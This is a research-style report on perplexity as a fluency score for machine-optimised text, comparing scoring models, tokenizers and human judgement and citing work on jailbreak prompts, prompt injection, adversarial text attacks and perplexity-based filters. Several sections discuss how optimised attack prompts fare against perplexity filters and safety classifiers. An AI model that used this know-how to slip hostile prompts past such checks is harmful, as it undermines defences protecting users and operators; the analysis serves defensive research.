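# When the model that scores fluency is not the one that reads: machine-optimised text across language models, tokenizers and people

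## What does a fluency score measure, and who else reads the text?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a piece of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence under that model. Each model uses a rule called a tokenizer to split text into tokens, and two models may split the same sentence differently.

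Researchers also write programs that search for text. Such a program alters a prompt, keeps the changes that raise some objective (say, the chance that a second model gives a particular answer), and repeats. If the program optimises nothing else, the result is usually gibberish. The usual measure of how predictable a text is to a model is perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Most of this literature uses "fluent" to mean low perplexity. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of prompts meant to override a model's instructions. Prompts from human experts had an average perplexity of 98.9, while those from a search with no fluency term averaged 17,464.

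Adding a penalty for high perplexity to the objective lowers the text's perplexity under the model that computes the penalty. But a different model often receives the text, and a person may read it too.

### The formula, by hand

The logarithm of a token's probability, its log-probability, is zero when the model is certain of the token and falls further below zero as the token becomes less probable. Perplexity averages these values over the text, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm:

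PPL = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)] )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. As an example, we can use the sentence "The dog chased the ball", with each word as one token and invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −2.303 |
| dog | 0.05 | −2.996 |
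| chased | 0.02 | −3.912 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| ball | 0.2 | −1.609 |

The logarithms add up to −11.513. Dividing by five gives −2.303, and exp(2.303) is 10. According to *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), such a number means that the model's choice at each step is, on average, equivalent to a pick among ten equally likely tokens.

If "ball" is changed to "theorem", with a probability of 0.00002, the perplexity jumps to about 63, though four of the five words are the same. In a fifty-token text that started at 10, the same swap would raise the score only to about 12. One odd word can therefore change a short text's score far more than a long one's. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) shows this with real output. Among its sample continuations, the one with the highest perplexity is well formed but uses "carrot"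 to modify "sound". The two with the lowest are one made of repetitions and one in very simple language.

A text's perplexity also depends on how it is computed. GPT-2, the model that comes up most often in this report, can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, so longer texts have to be scored in pieces. In an example from Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, GPT-2 Large scores 19.44 on a standard test text split into separate blocks, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that most tokens have more context before them. The method of averaging across texts also affects the result. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) takes the mean of each text's perplexity, while *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) pools the log-probabilities of all texts and exponentiates once. For two equally long texts with perplexities of 10 and 1,000, the first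 method gives 505 and the second gives 100.

The average is over tokens, so the tokenizer affects the result. Some researchers therefore compare models by character-level perplexity, which averages over characters instead.

### Penalty, filter and grade

A search can use perplexity (PPL) as a penalty. In the simplest form, the program maximises the objective minus λ × log PPL, where λ sets how much of the effect it will give up for more predictable text. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes the usual motive as favouring natural, human-like prompts. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) cites earlier work from 2020 by Han and colleagues, who minimised perplexity under GPT-2 while searching for sentences that would mislead grammar-tagging programs. Han and colleagues called their aim fluency and, citing a 2018 paper by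 Xu and colleagues, defined it as how likely it is that a human produced the text. They measured this human-based definition with GPT-2, and the mismatch has stayed in the literature.

Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of incoming prompts with GPT-2 and tested whether a cut-off could separate machine-made attack strings from ordinary requests. Nearly 90 percent of their attack strings scored above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored even higher, so this kind of filter also rejects some harmless prompts.

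Researchers also use perplexity to grade finished text, especially in work on diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and fill in many tokens at once. Researchers normally grade a language model by the perplexity it assigns to real text outside its training data. For diffusion models, the exact probabilities are impractical to compute, so researchers have the model generate text and then score that text with a frozen outside model. As *Beyond Masks* (2026) notes, the formula is the same in both cases, but the source of the text and the scoring model are different.

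That exchange alters what a low number means. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, write out the two cases. Let P be real text, R the model that computes the probabilities, and G a generator. Before averaging over tokens and exponentiating, the two quantities are:

real text under R = entropy of P + divergence of P from R

generated text under R = entropy of G + divergence of G from R

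Entropy is roughly how varied the text is, and divergence is how far apart two distributions are. In the first line, P is the same for every candidate model, so only a better match can lower the total. In the second line, the entropy is that of the generator being tested, so the generator can lower its score either by matching R more closely or by varying its output less. A program that always prints R's most probable sequence gets the best possible score. A very heavy fluency penalty also pushes a search toward that sequence, though the search's other objective limits the effect.

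### Who scores and who reads

Four parties are involved. The search program produces the text. The scorer is the model whose probabilities are used to calculate perplexity. The target is the model whose behaviour the text should affect. The human reader may be a user, a security auditor or someone checking logs. Both the target and the human count as readers here because the text finally reaches them.

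| Use of the score | Search program | Scorer | Target | Which parties coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in a search | Consults the scorer as it works | Often the target, sometimes GPT-2 | The model under attack or test | Often scorer and target |
| Filter on incoming text | May not know the scorer | A model the defender picks | The model behind the filter | Usually none |
| Reported grade | Has finished its work | A fixed outside model, often GPT-2 Large | None, if the text is ordinary generated text | Usually none |

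The human reader coincides with the scorer in no row.

The choice of scoring model also depends on whether a researcher is working on attacks or defences. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys prompts that get past a model's safety training and the defences against them. It reports that papers that generate such prompts typically compute perplexity with the target model. Papers on defence more often score all the text with one separate model, so that their classifiers get every perplexity score on the same scale. The survey describes that separate model as state of the art. This seems generous, because the defence paper it cites, by Alon and Kamfonas, used GPT-2, which was four years old by then.

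Both habits make sense. Someone already running the target can get its probabilities with little extra computation, and a defender who wants to compare texts needs a fixed yardstick. Li and colleagues are an exception, since they work on the attacking side but score with GPT-2. Problems arise when a conclusion based on one scorer is applied to the other. Yi and colleagues say that defence classifiers are less likely to catch prompts with lower perplexity, but by their own account the low perplexity is typically measured with the target, while the classifier uses something else.

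*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* also infers that simple likelihood-based defences are unlikely to detect its generated prompts, because their perplexity under the target model was about the same as that of harmless user prompts. This is a fair inference if the filter scores text with the target model, but detection by a filter that uses GPT-2 would have to be measured separately.

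### Why the scorer is still GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 is long obsolete for generating text, but researchers still regularly use it to score text. In July 2026, *Language Re-generation* (2026) used the base version to check whether sentences rebuilt from scrambled input were moving back towards ordinary English. In October, *RangeSWA* (2026) scored long generated texts with GPT-2 Large. In November, *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) did the same, after converting its model's output back into plain text and retokenizing it with GPT-2's tokenizer.

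One reason to use GPT-2 to score fluency is its size. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Large* page, which is small enough to score thousands of texts with little compute. Another reason is that GPT-2 is free. Hugging Face's *gpt2* page offers the base version under the permissive MIT licence. Hugging Face metadata lists about 7.4 million downloads of that version.

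Custom is probably the main reason papers use GPT-2 to score fluency. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* uses GPT-2 Large "following prior work". Li and colleagues use GPT-2 "following standard practices" and cite Hugging Face, whose guide to perplexity loads GPT-2 Large in its example code. Keeping the same scorer is defensible, because scores from a new one can't be compared directly with earlier results. But none of these reasons concerns how well GPT-2 stands in for a current model or a person.

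Some researchers now score fluency with newer models than GPT-2. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* uses Llama-3, on the grounds that its larger vocabulary and richer representation of meaning make it more accurate for modern text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* uses OLMo2-13B, which is about seventeen times the size of GPT-2 Large. OLMo2-13B still gave repetitive text one of the lowest perplexities in that paper, so a newer scorer doesn't remove every problem.

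### Fluent, natural, readable

Papers use these words almost interchangeably. Yi and colleagues describe perplexity as a measure of "readability and fluency". *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) labels GPT-2 perplexity "naturalness". Li and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their prompts meet "human acceptability thresholds", and their evidence is a GPT-2 perplexity of 127.68. Human ratings can also combine these qualities. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), two annotators scored texts from 1 to 5, giving higher marks to text that was more "fluent and natural", and their agreement was moderate.

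Fluency here means only low perplexity under a named scorer. Naturalness is how likely a competent reader thinks the text is to turn up in ordinary use. Readability is whether a reader can follow the text. Some researchers now assess this by asking a model in words instead of measuring its probabilities, and a model used this way is a readability judge. "The dog chased the theorem" is readable, not very natural, and not fluent under the invented probabilities above. None of the three guarantees that a text is correct. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) calls perplexity a weak proxy for fluency or grammatical naturalness and points out that a fluent sentence can still carry the wrong meaning.

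Franca and Tong wrote a program whose output scores well for fluency, though no reader would take it for English prose. The program lists the 400 most frequent tokens of a web-text collection in order of frequency and then starts again from the top, so the output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". GPT-2 Large gives it a perplexity of 19.6, where lower is better. Text from Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, gets 20.7, and real web text gets 17.1.

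Lower perplexity doesn't reliably mean more natural text. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, real web text has a perplexity of 25.4 under GPT-2, while highly repetitive text scores far lower and near-noise scores far higher. If perplexity tracks naturalness at all, natural text falls in a middle band, and a search that minimises the score may produce text that falls below it.

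Franca and Tong call the score a double proxy: a model substitutes for a human, and likelihood substitutes for quality. When the text is going to another model, the scorer also substitutes for that model. A low perplexity under one model must be some evidence of how fluent a different reader would find the text, whether that reader is a larger model, a model with another tokenizer, or a person. The gap between 98.9 and 17,464, for example, reflects a difference that most readers would see at a glance. The score is harder to interpret when a program has selected the text for scoring well, because the score was then part of the search and is no longer an independent check on the result.

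## Why can text satisfy one scorer and fail another?

On ordinary text, language models largely agree about what is predictable. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) scored one collection of human and machine-written texts with four models and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.88 and 0.94 for every pair of models. It was 0.90 for GPT-2 Medium and Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than twenty times as large. Some of this agreement probably comes from the mix of texts, because the machine-written ones included both endless repetition and near-gibberish, which almost any scorers would place at opposite ends of the ranking. The agreement still supports using GPT-2 to score text that nobody has optimised.

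A search keeps text that has a strong effect and still passes the fluency limit. Strange text can pass that limit if the scorer rates it as more fluent than it is. Two scorers can therefore agree on almost all ordinary text but disagree on a search's output, because the search selects for the rare texts on which they differ.

### A toy model with one scorer

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose every text has a naturalness n, and each scorer's fluency score is n plus that scorer's own error. The error might come from a gap in the scorer's training data or from a passage it has memorised.

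score under scorer 1 = n + e₁

score under scorer 2 = n + e₂

All three quantities are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Naturalness has a variance of 0.8 and each error a variance of 0.2. Each score then has a variance of 1, so one unit is one standard deviation, and the two scores correlate at 0.8. Higher scores mean more fluent text.

Some texts that score exactly 0, the average, under scorer 1 have average naturalness and no error. Others are unnatural but have an error that raises their score to 0. Among all the texts with this score, n still averages 0, but its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its standard deviation is 0.4.

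Search objectives often favour unnatural text, which is why a search with no fluency term usually ends in gibberish. If the objective had nothing to do with naturalness, the search would end near n = 0 and do no damage. When the objective favours unnatural text, the search pushes n as low as it can while holding the first score at 0. If n falls three standard deviations, to −1.2, scorer 1 still gives the text an average score because its error of +1.2 cancels the loss. The search did not use scorer 2, so that scorer's error is still zero on average, and it gives the text −1.2 on average. About 88 percent of ordinary texts would score higher.

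About one in 740 of the average-scoring texts is this unnatural, so a researcher who compared the two scorers on a few hundred random texts would probably not see one.

Choosing the most fluent of 10,000 random texts works out very differently:

| How the text was found | Score under scorer 1 | Average naturalness | Average score under scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for another goal, with scorer 1 held at average | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
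| Most fluent of 10,000 random texts | 3.85 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

About a fifth of the top score among 10,000 texts comes from a scoring error that happens to favour the text, and the rest comes from real naturalness. Scorer 2 still rates that text above all but about one in a thousand. So in this model, selecting for fluency does little harm, and the damage comes from pursuing another goal under a fluency limit.

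A stricter limit under scorer 1 helps, but it would have to be 1.5 standard deviations above average to bring the search's text back to average under scorer 2. A better scorer also helps, but only partly. With a correlation of 0.9, close to the real figure for GPT-2 Medium and Llama, the search that goes three deviations down still reaches −0.9. A stronger search that goes five deviations down reaches −1.5, which is worse than the original result with the poorer scorer.

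### What the normal distribution leaves out

The model doesn't determine how far a search can go, so three standard deviations is an assumption. Under a normal distribution, only about one text in 3.5 million has an error at least five standard deviations below the mean. A search could still find one, because a twelve-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 2 × 10⁵⁶ possible forms, and the search doesn't choose among them at random.

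Most of those forms are also strings that no one would write. The correlation between two scorers comes from ordinary text, and there is no reason to expect errors of the same size or shape on other text, so the toy model is probably too optimistic.

Assuming that the two scorers' errors are independent overstates the gap between their scores. Models learn from overlapping text and share some errors, such as assigning very low perplexity to repetition. Text that exploits a shared error would also score better under scorer 2, but it would be no more natural to a person.

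The model also assumes that a higher score always means more natural text on average. This is roughly true over most of the range, but not at the top.

### Why the most probable text is unnatural

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) is the standard reference here. The researchers had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents using several methods, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, and measured their perplexity under the same model. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and extends the most probable ones. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and nucleus sampling does the same after cutting off the least probable tokens.

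| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling (95% of probability) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produce text that is bland or stuck in a loop. Its perplexity is still far lower than that of human writing, and lower perplexity is usually read as a sign of better English. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, and that this held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whatever their length. Once a text starts to loop, each further repetition therefore lowers its perplexity.

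The human text had a much lower probability per token than the beam-search output, so beam search missing sentences with even higher probability can't fully explain the difference. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the difference is intrinsic to language, because people try not to state the obvious and so don't make every word as predictable as possible.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how human ratings of sentences change across the whole range of probabilities. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with a sentence's log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, an effect they called the likelihood trap. For a 30-token sentence, the length in the paper's main experiment, the turning point is a perplexity of about 7. In one of their examples, a sensible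 continuation of a sentence about the Atlanta Falcons has a log-probability of −74, while a continuation that soon copies the prompt has −14.

Random sampling seldom falls into the trap, because sentences beyond the turning point made up less than 0.5 percent of the model's total probability. But the trap still undermines the reassuring half of the toy model. Among 10,000 samples from GPT-2, up to about 50 would lie beyond that point, and the most probable sample would very likely be one of them. A second scorer might well rate that sample highly too, although a person would find it dull.

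Information theory explains why the most probable text is so unlike normal text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Over 100 flips, the single most probable sequence is 100 heads, but that is too predictable to be a normal result. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 10²⁸ such sequences, so people expect a result near 60 heads and nearly always get one.

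The typical set is the collection of sequences whose average negative log-probability per symbol is close to its expected value, the entropy of the process. For long sequences, it contains nearly all the probability, yet it often excludes the most probable sequence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a random draw almost never produces the most probable text and, separately, that nobody would want it, because wholly predictable text carries almost no information.

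Strictly, the classical theorem doesn't cover language models. It requires a process whose statistics don't change over time and that can always reach every state again. A text that ends breaks the second condition. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, 2024) proved a version without these requirements, in which the log-perplexity of a long model-generated text approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions along that text. They confirmed this with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The result doesn't measure quality, and some of their very long generated texts were typical but repetitive or ungrammatical.

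This theorem doesn't have to hold for human text. Under Llama 3.1 8B, an article from *Harper's Magazine* had a log-perplexity several standard deviations above the entropy. The gap may come partly from the method, since Mudireddy and colleagues calculated the entropy from only about a hundred tokens at each step. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* fell below the entropy, and the *Alice* excerpt had a perplexity below 1.08. These low scores were due to memorisation rather than dull prose. A scorer that had never seen the books would presumably give the same excerpts ordinary scores, so this is a real example of the private error in the toy model.

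Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed that text seems human when its information content (its negative log-probability) is close to the model's entropy. They collected ratings of more than 3,000 stories and summaries. Raters judged the stories on fluency and naturalness, and those with information content within one standard deviation of the entropy scored significantly higher than those outside that range. The worst-rated stories tended to have too little information rather than too much, which may be partly because several of the generation methods used search for high-probability text.

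Natural text has middling probability on average, but not at every word, because people mix very predictable words with a few surprising ones. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that about three quarters of the tokens in human texts were among the model's five most probable choices, while 4 to 7 percent ranked below the hundredth. Locally typical sampling, proposed by Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, keeps only tokens whose information is near the entropy at that step. At a strict setting, it would have ruled out 54.9 percent of the tokens that people wrote. An average score can't distinguish the human mixture from a different one with the same average.

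### The price of fluency

The clearest measurements of what a fluency penalty costs come from interpretability, where researchers try to find out what a single neuron in a language model responds to. One method is to search for the prompt that activates the neuron most strongly. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a fluency term so that people could read the result. For a prompt t, the search maximises the neuron's activation f(t) minus the usual perplexity penalty:

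L(t) = f(t) − λ × log PPL(t)

When the weight λ is 1, a prompt with 2.7 times the perplexity is worth choosing only if it raises the activation by more than 1.

The best weight varies from neuron to neuron, so Thompson and colleagues ran the search with eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and reported the trade-off curve. A prompt is on the curve if the search found no other prompt with both higher activation and lower perplexity. For one neuron in the second layer of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the curve includes these points:

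| Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|
| 42 | −0.05 |
| 82 | 2.59 |
| 549 | 4.71 |
| 2,057 | 5.89 |
| 156,520 | 6.71 |

Activation rises steeply with perplexity at first, then very little. Raising the perplexity from 42 to 82 takes the neuron from inactive to an activation of 2.59, while the last step multiplies the perplexity by 76 and adds only 0.82. The formula selects a different prompt from the published points for this neuron depending on the weight λ: the one with a perplexity of 42 when λ is 10, 549 when λ is 1 and 156,520 when λ is 0.1. A single reported result therefore depends heavily on the choice of λ.

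These perplexities look high partly because the prompts are only twelve tokens long, which gives the model little context. Ordinary twelve-token extracts from Pythia's training text have an average log-perplexity of 3.7 (a perplexity of about 40), with a standard deviation of 1.1 on the log scale. The prompt with a perplexity of 82 is therefore only about 0.6 standard deviations above average, while the one at 156,520 is 7.5 above. Yet the prompt at 82 contains "discoursing agencies", a phrase few readers would expect. As in the toy model, unusual wording gets an ordinary score, though this is only one example.

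The search can also find text that activates a neuron more strongly than real text of the same perplexity. For another neuron, which responds to phrases such as "for example", Thompson and colleagues compared the optimised prompts with the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of real text. At a log-perplexity of 4, the optimised prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. But when the researchers tried to match random directions in the model's internal activity, with log-perplexity below 6, scanning 100 million tokens of real text worked slightly better than the search.

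A published curve shows only what a particular search found. Across sixty runs on the "for example" neuron, the highest activation at a log-perplexity below 5 varied from 0 to 8.6, depending on the random starting prompt. Perplexity also depends on the scorer. Pythia-12B was both target and scorer in these experiments, so the same prompts could form a different curve if another model scored them. Thompson and colleagues report that larger scorers produced prompts that people found easier to understand, but they give no measurements of this.

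Penalising disfluent text also weakens searches with other objectives. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for garbled prompts that make a model respond much as it does to a normal one. Using 100 prompts, they measured how much the distribution of responses differed from the original. The search without a fluency penalty came closer than the search with one in 70 percent of comparisons. The penalised search still beat prompts that GPT-4 had reconstructed from the responses 81 percent of the time.

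The benefit of the fluency penalty to human readers is less clear. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) repeated the neuron-style search on directions in the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with penalty weights from 0.3 to 9. Heavier penalties led to weaker activations. Three raters, one of them an author, then judged how easily they could see in each prompt what the direction responded to. A penalty of 1.0 made no significant difference to their ratings. With no penalty, the prompts with the strongest activations were usually the easiest to interpret. The raters were looking for a recognisable pattern, not natural English, so a prompt could get high ratings and still look like gibberish to anyone else.

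## Does text that one model finds fluent stay fluent for another model?

Whether text stays fluent for another model depends on how it was produced. Different models give nearly the same perplexity to text from a generator trained on ordinary writing. For text that a search has adjusted to suit one scorer, the evidence is older and weaker, and it gives little reason to expect the same agreement.

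### Text from a trained generator

Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, studied prompts that make a model give extremely long answers. Some of their candidate prompts came from Cola-DLM, a diffusion language model with about 2.3 billion parameters, trained on real text. Others came from a random mapping, which turns random numbers into tokens, choosing each one independently of its neighbours.

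In the main experiment, a search looked for prompts to which a target model responded with at least 20,000 tokens. The search took no account of perplexity, so it never optimised a prompt against a scorer. Al-Lawati and colleagues calculated perplexity afterwards, once under the target and once under a reference scorer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged over characters, because a tokenizer may split a rare character into several pieces that are easy to predict. These are the medians for the successful prompts:

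| Target | Generated text, under target | Generated text, under Llama-3.1-8B | Random strings, under target | Random strings, under Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.9 | 4.7 | 6,800,000 | 24,000 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3.2 | 3.4 | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.3 | 3.6 | 15,000 | 17,000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.6 | 3.8 | 170,000 | 42,000 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 110,000 | 54,000 |
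| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 57,000 | 36,000 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

For the generated text, the two scores never differ by more than about 9 percent. Probabilities aren't available for two commercial targets, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the generated prompts that worked on them were scored only under Llama-3.1-8B. The median score was 4.1 for prompts that worked on GPT-5.4 and 4.8 for those that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

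Perplexity for the random strings differs most between two closely related models: Llama-3.1-8B, the reference scorer, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it. The fine-tuned model's perplexity for these strings is about 280 times as high, although the two models' perplexities for the generated text are almost the same. The random strings consist mostly of characters from rare scripts, mixed together. Fine-tuning apparently changed the probabilities of such strings enormously but hardly changed those of English, perhaps because the fine-tuning data contained nothing like the random strings.

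Despite that gap, the strings are gibberish under either model. But the toy model left out disagreement over unnatural text, and the gap is a real example of it.

The models' median scores for generated text match, but two models could still disagree about individual prompts. The scorers are all fairly recent models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't cover GPT-2.

### Agreement on a mediocre score

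The models agree about the generated text, but it is not especially natural. It is recognisably English, with invented product names and sentences that break off. Al-Lawati and colleagues compared it with 735 real user prompts, chosen for their similar word counts, from OASST1, a public collection of conversations with assistants. Under Llama-3.1-8B, the median character-level perplexity was 1.9 for the real prompts and 3.6 for the generated ones.

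This difference compounds with every character. At four characters per token, perplexities of 1.9 and 3.6 per character correspond to about 13 and 168 per token. The paper's token-level medians for successful generated prompts fit this estimate, ranging from 95 to 286 for six targets. OASST1 has been public since 2023, so Llama-3.1-8B may have seen some of the real prompts in training, which would exaggerate the difference.

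Al-Lawati and colleagues then set a perplexity filter to reject 1 percent of the real prompts. It still flagged 68 percent of the generated prompts and every random string. When set to reject 5 percent of real prompts, it flagged 94 percent of the generated ones. Two safety classifiers, which don't measure perplexity, flagged only 16 and 10 percent of the generated prompts, probably because the prompts contain nothing harmful.

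The paper calls the generated prompts "far closer to natural text", which is therefore true only in comparison with the random strings. The generated prompts are moderately predictable for all seven target models and the reference scorer, and real prompts would presumably be more predictable for all of them.

### Why this wasn't a hard test

In the toy model, the damage comes from an objective that favours unnatural text. The objective in the search for long answers doesn't seem to have favoured such text, at least among the texts that Cola-DLM can produce. On four of six targets, the successful prompts were clearly more predictable than the generator's initial samples, with length-adjusted perplexities 0.46 to 0.67 times those of the samples. On the other two, the ratios were 0.93 and 1.01. The objective therefore did little to steer the search toward text that one scorer overrates.

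A search that swaps tokens freely can reach almost any string, but one that alters only the generator's random input can reach only text the generator produces. The text's fluency in this experiment therefore depends mainly on Cola-DLM.

A second experiment in the same paper used a stronger optimiser, which repeatedly adjusted the random input to lengthen the answers. With Cola-DLM, the twelve prompts with the longest answers had median perplexities of 4.3 to 5.4 under the three targets, compared with 19.7 to 27.5 for the random mapping. One of the nine Cola-DLM runs scored 11.3, so the generator doesn't guarantee a consistent score. This experiment involved the most optimisation in the paper, but Al-Lawati and colleagues reported only the targets' scores for its prompts. The optimiser's objective also did not include fluency.

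### Text optimised under one model's fluency term

Two tables from 2022 and 2024 offer an indirect test for text that a search has optimised for fluency. Both include the method from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), which changes some words in a text so that a classifier puts it in the wrong category. Its objective combines the classifier's error with penalties for poor fluency and for straying from the original meaning.

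The language model that computes the fluency penalty must have the same tokenizer as the target, because the search feeds the same token probabilities to both. When GPT-2 was the target, an unmodified GPT-2 also computed the penalty. BERT fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so it can't compute an ordinary perplexity, and Guo and colleagues trained a separate next-token model for it on Wikipedia articles.

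In the samples, altered news reports contained fused words and stray fragments when the penalty was left out, and real words in odd places, such as "consumers" for "computers", when it was included. But Guo and colleagues published no perplexities for their output.

Two later papers ran the method against BERT. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) scored the results with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2. A model with BERT's tokenizer has to guide this search, so both papers scored the text with a different model from the one that guided it.

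Both papers also tested BERT-Attack, which replaces words with others that BERT predicts would fit the context. It has no perplexity penalty. The table shows perplexity per token, with the share of texts for which the method fooled the classifier in brackets:

| Texts | Guo's method, under GPT-2 | BERT-Attack, under GPT-2 | Guo's method, under GPT-2 XL | BERT-Attack, under GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
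| Film reviews (SST-2) | 296 (83%) | 347 (70%) | 314 (86%) | 411 (86%) |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 124 (48%) | 102 (70%) | 1,473 (64%) | 384 (64%) |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 715 (98%) | 290 (92%) | 290 (93%) | 235 (89%) |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 747 (77%) | 443 (68%) | 471 (68%) | 329 (65%) |
| News (AG News) | 193 (47%) | 118 (30%) | 457 (70%) | 561 (62%) |

In seven of the ten comparisons, the method with a fluency penalty produced less fluent text than the method without one. But the methods' success rates differ, and a method that fools the classifier more often has probably also succeeded on harder texts, which need more changes and so end up with higher perplexity. This may have happened with the news texts scored by GPT-2, where Guo's method succeeded on 47 percent and BERT-Attack on 30 percent.

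Unequal success can't explain every case, though. On the question-and-answer texts scored by GPT-2, Guo's method succeeded less often and still had a higher perplexity. On the same dataset under GPT-2 XL, the two methods succeeded almost equally often, but Guo's method had nearly four times the perplexity. The film reviews under GPT-2 XL are the best counterexample, because success was again almost equal and the fluency penalty was associated with a lower score.

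Guo's method produced text with lower perplexity than TextFooler, another word-substitution method, which draws on a list of similar words, in seven of those ten comparisons, although here too the success rates often differ widely. The fluency penalty may therefore have kept some of its benefit when the GPT-2 models scored the text. BERT-Attack's text could be fluent simply because BERT suggests words that suit the context.

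There are other reasons for caution. Hou and colleagues let most methods change at most a quarter of the words, but Guo's method has no such limit. The Wikipedia model may also have been a poor measure of fluency in film reviews and questions. Most importantly, neither table gives the perplexity under the model that guided the search. A text that scores 715 under GPT-2 may have scored 50 under that model, which would mean its fluency didn't carry over, or 700, which would mean the search never produced very fluent text.

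The figures for Guo's method also differ too much between the two papers to compare. On the question-and-answer texts, its perplexity is 124 in one and 1,473 in the other. GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL were trained on the same data, so the choice between them is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. Hou and colleagues chose different weights for the meaning penalty on different datasets, and the papers may also have scored different parts of each text.

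Hou and colleagues' own method, TextGrad, produces up to twenty successful candidates and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. Its text was more fluent than BERT-Attack's on all five datasets when scored with GPT-2 XL. This fits the toy model, in which picking the most fluent of a set does little harm. But when Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran TextGrad and scored its text with GPT-2, the model TextGrad selects with, the text was less fluent than BERT-Attack's on four of the five. TextGrad also succeeded more often on all five datasets in their tests. But on the MNLI sentence pairs, where the success rates were within two points, TextGrad's perplexity was still 360 against BERT-Attack's 290.

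Abad Rocamora and colleagues themselves warn against using perplexity to judge whether a reader would notice an alteration. In their example, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2 and "This film is bad" has 237, while misspelling "good" raises the first sentence's perplexity to 1,045. Even an ordinary four-word sentence can therefore have a perplexity above 100. Neither table includes the unaltered texts, so it is hard to tell how much any of the methods reduced fluency.

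### Effect and fluency transfer separately

In papers on optimised text, "transfer" often means that a text found using one model has the same effect on another, which is a separate question from whether it stays fluent. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested whether effects transfer across 13 open models. They took strings that a search had optimised to make certain models answer harmful requests, and measured how much those strings increased harmful answers from other models.

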